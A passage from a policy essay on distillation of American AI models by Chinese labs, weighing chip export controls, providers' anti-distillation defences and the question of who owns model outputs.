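$$\text{lag in months}=12\times\frac{\log k-\log d}{\log G}$$

With G at 10 and d at 3, which is within Epoch AI's tentative guess, distillation shortens the lag by almost six months. Halving the lab's chips adds 3.6 months to the lag, whatever d is. Distillation therefore offsets part of the harm chip controls do to Chinese labs, but in this calculation it does not make the controls less useful, so a government that wanted to preserve the American lead would have no reason to drop them because of distillation.

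This conclusion depends on d staying the same when chips become scarcer. Distillation would offset part of the effect of tighter controls if the labs with the fewest chips gain most from it. Anthropic has argued instead that a lab needs many chips to make good use of the teacher model's answers, so tighter controls would also make distillation less valuable. The table suggests that this is wrong for fine-tuning, which needs few chips. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, in which the student must generate its own attempts, and labs now spend much more on this than DeepSeek did on R1.

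The argument that distillation proves the controls are working has a different weakness, which is that it assumes labs with plenty of chips would distil much less, or not at all. Yet Nvidia, which makes the chips, has distilled Chinese models. Claude's answers are also so cheap that any lab with a weaker model would be tempted to distil them, however many chips it had. Chinese labs clearly do lack chips, but distillation is poor evidence of it.

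Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If that is right, controls on renting overseas computing could slow Moonshot down a great deal, whether or not distillation is also restricted.

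Zhipu's case is less clear. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. Earlier reports attributed the delay to a chip shortage, but one of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The new chip rule can't explain the missed date, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing providers three more months. But the source said the rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

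Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to affect the post-training of intermediate releases first, and limits on computing to delay flagships, which need a large pre-training run (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026; "SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). On 23 November, Zhipu released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. By Chan's reasoning, this suggests that chips are the bigger problem, but it is a single release, and a flagship needs post-training as well.

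Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad, according to Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. Losing access to American models' answers should hurt Alibaba less than Moonshot, so if both fall behind in 2027, the chip rule is the more likely cause.

Chip controls also have a drawback that grows over time. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Chan expects the controls to widen the gap at first but leave China's AI industry less vulnerable later. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will have lost much of its leverage, though that might have happened even without the controls, because the Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless of US policy.

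### Defences at the labs and who pays for them

The reports about GLM-5.5 suggest that Just Security was too pessimistic in the spring, when it dismissed the labs' own defences as triage that would not deter anyone. According to VOA, OpenAI has also said it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Defences are useful if they make good training data slower and more expensive to collect, even if some queries get through.

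Identity checks are the obvious measure, but they affect many innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its software catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 others. If the provider banned them all, more than four in five bans would be mistakes, so it would do better to ask those customers for identification or limit their use of the model. A determined lab could still pay real people to open accounts, or buy transcripts second-hand, as SenseTime allegedly did.

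Providers can also change what they send back. In October Anthropic introduced a "preserved thinking" function, which stops users from altering a conversation's history. This makes it harder to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. It also inconveniences developers who edit that history for ordinary reasons, such as removing a mistake before an agent continues.

Hiding the reasoning altogether hinders research. Guha and colleagues could compare Claude 3.7 with R1 as a teacher only because Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning to customers at the time. Researchers who want to know why a model gave a dangerous answer also lose useful evidence. The leading labs are unlikely to show long reasoning again because it is such valuable training data, but they could give vetted researchers access to it.

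Sharing intelligence between AI companies burdens customers less. A reseller that one provider bans will often try another, and Anthropic has already used reports from other companies to identify the labs behind its traffic. OpenAI has asked the government to help with this. Companies would have to be careful about passing on customers' data and about appearing to agree on whom to serve, but sharing the payment details and network addresses of known resellers would help a lot.

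None of this protects training recipes. Restricting knowledge of each method to the researchers who work on it might, but researchers would lose time whenever they couldn't discuss a problem with the person who had already solved it. A lab could reasonably limit such restrictions to the few methods that rivals are unlikely to discover soon. If it stopped publishing altogether, American universities and small companies would lose out too, and unlike DeepSeek, they can't make up for it by running large experiments of their own.

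Nathan Lambert calls Washington's reaction a "distillation panic" and fears that broad rules against a standard technique would mainly harm Americans who build open models. They also train on stronger models' outputs, and they have less money for lawyers than Alibaba. His argument is strong against a general ban on unauthorised distillation, which would be easy to enforce against a university in Seattle but very hard to enforce in Beijing. It is much weaker against closing fake accounts or sanctioning the people who sell them. A law could exempt research and small-scale use, but Congress would first have to agree on a definition of distillation.

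### Who owns an answer?

Sanctions and lawsuits would be easier to justify if Claude's answers were Anthropic's property. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught, and existing law gives American labs little help. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright, which rules out copyright for most text a model writes by itself. OpenAI's terms have also long given customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the outputs. That leaves contract law, but an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment against a lab in China.

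Congress could create a new legal right in model outputs, but American labs might regret it. They trained their models on large amounts of other people's text, often without permission, and have defended this in court as fair use. If training on a model's answers without permission were theft, novelists and newspapers would ask why training on their work was not. A law against obtaining access by fraud would avoid this problem, because it would punish the use of false accounts without changing whether training on the text is legal.
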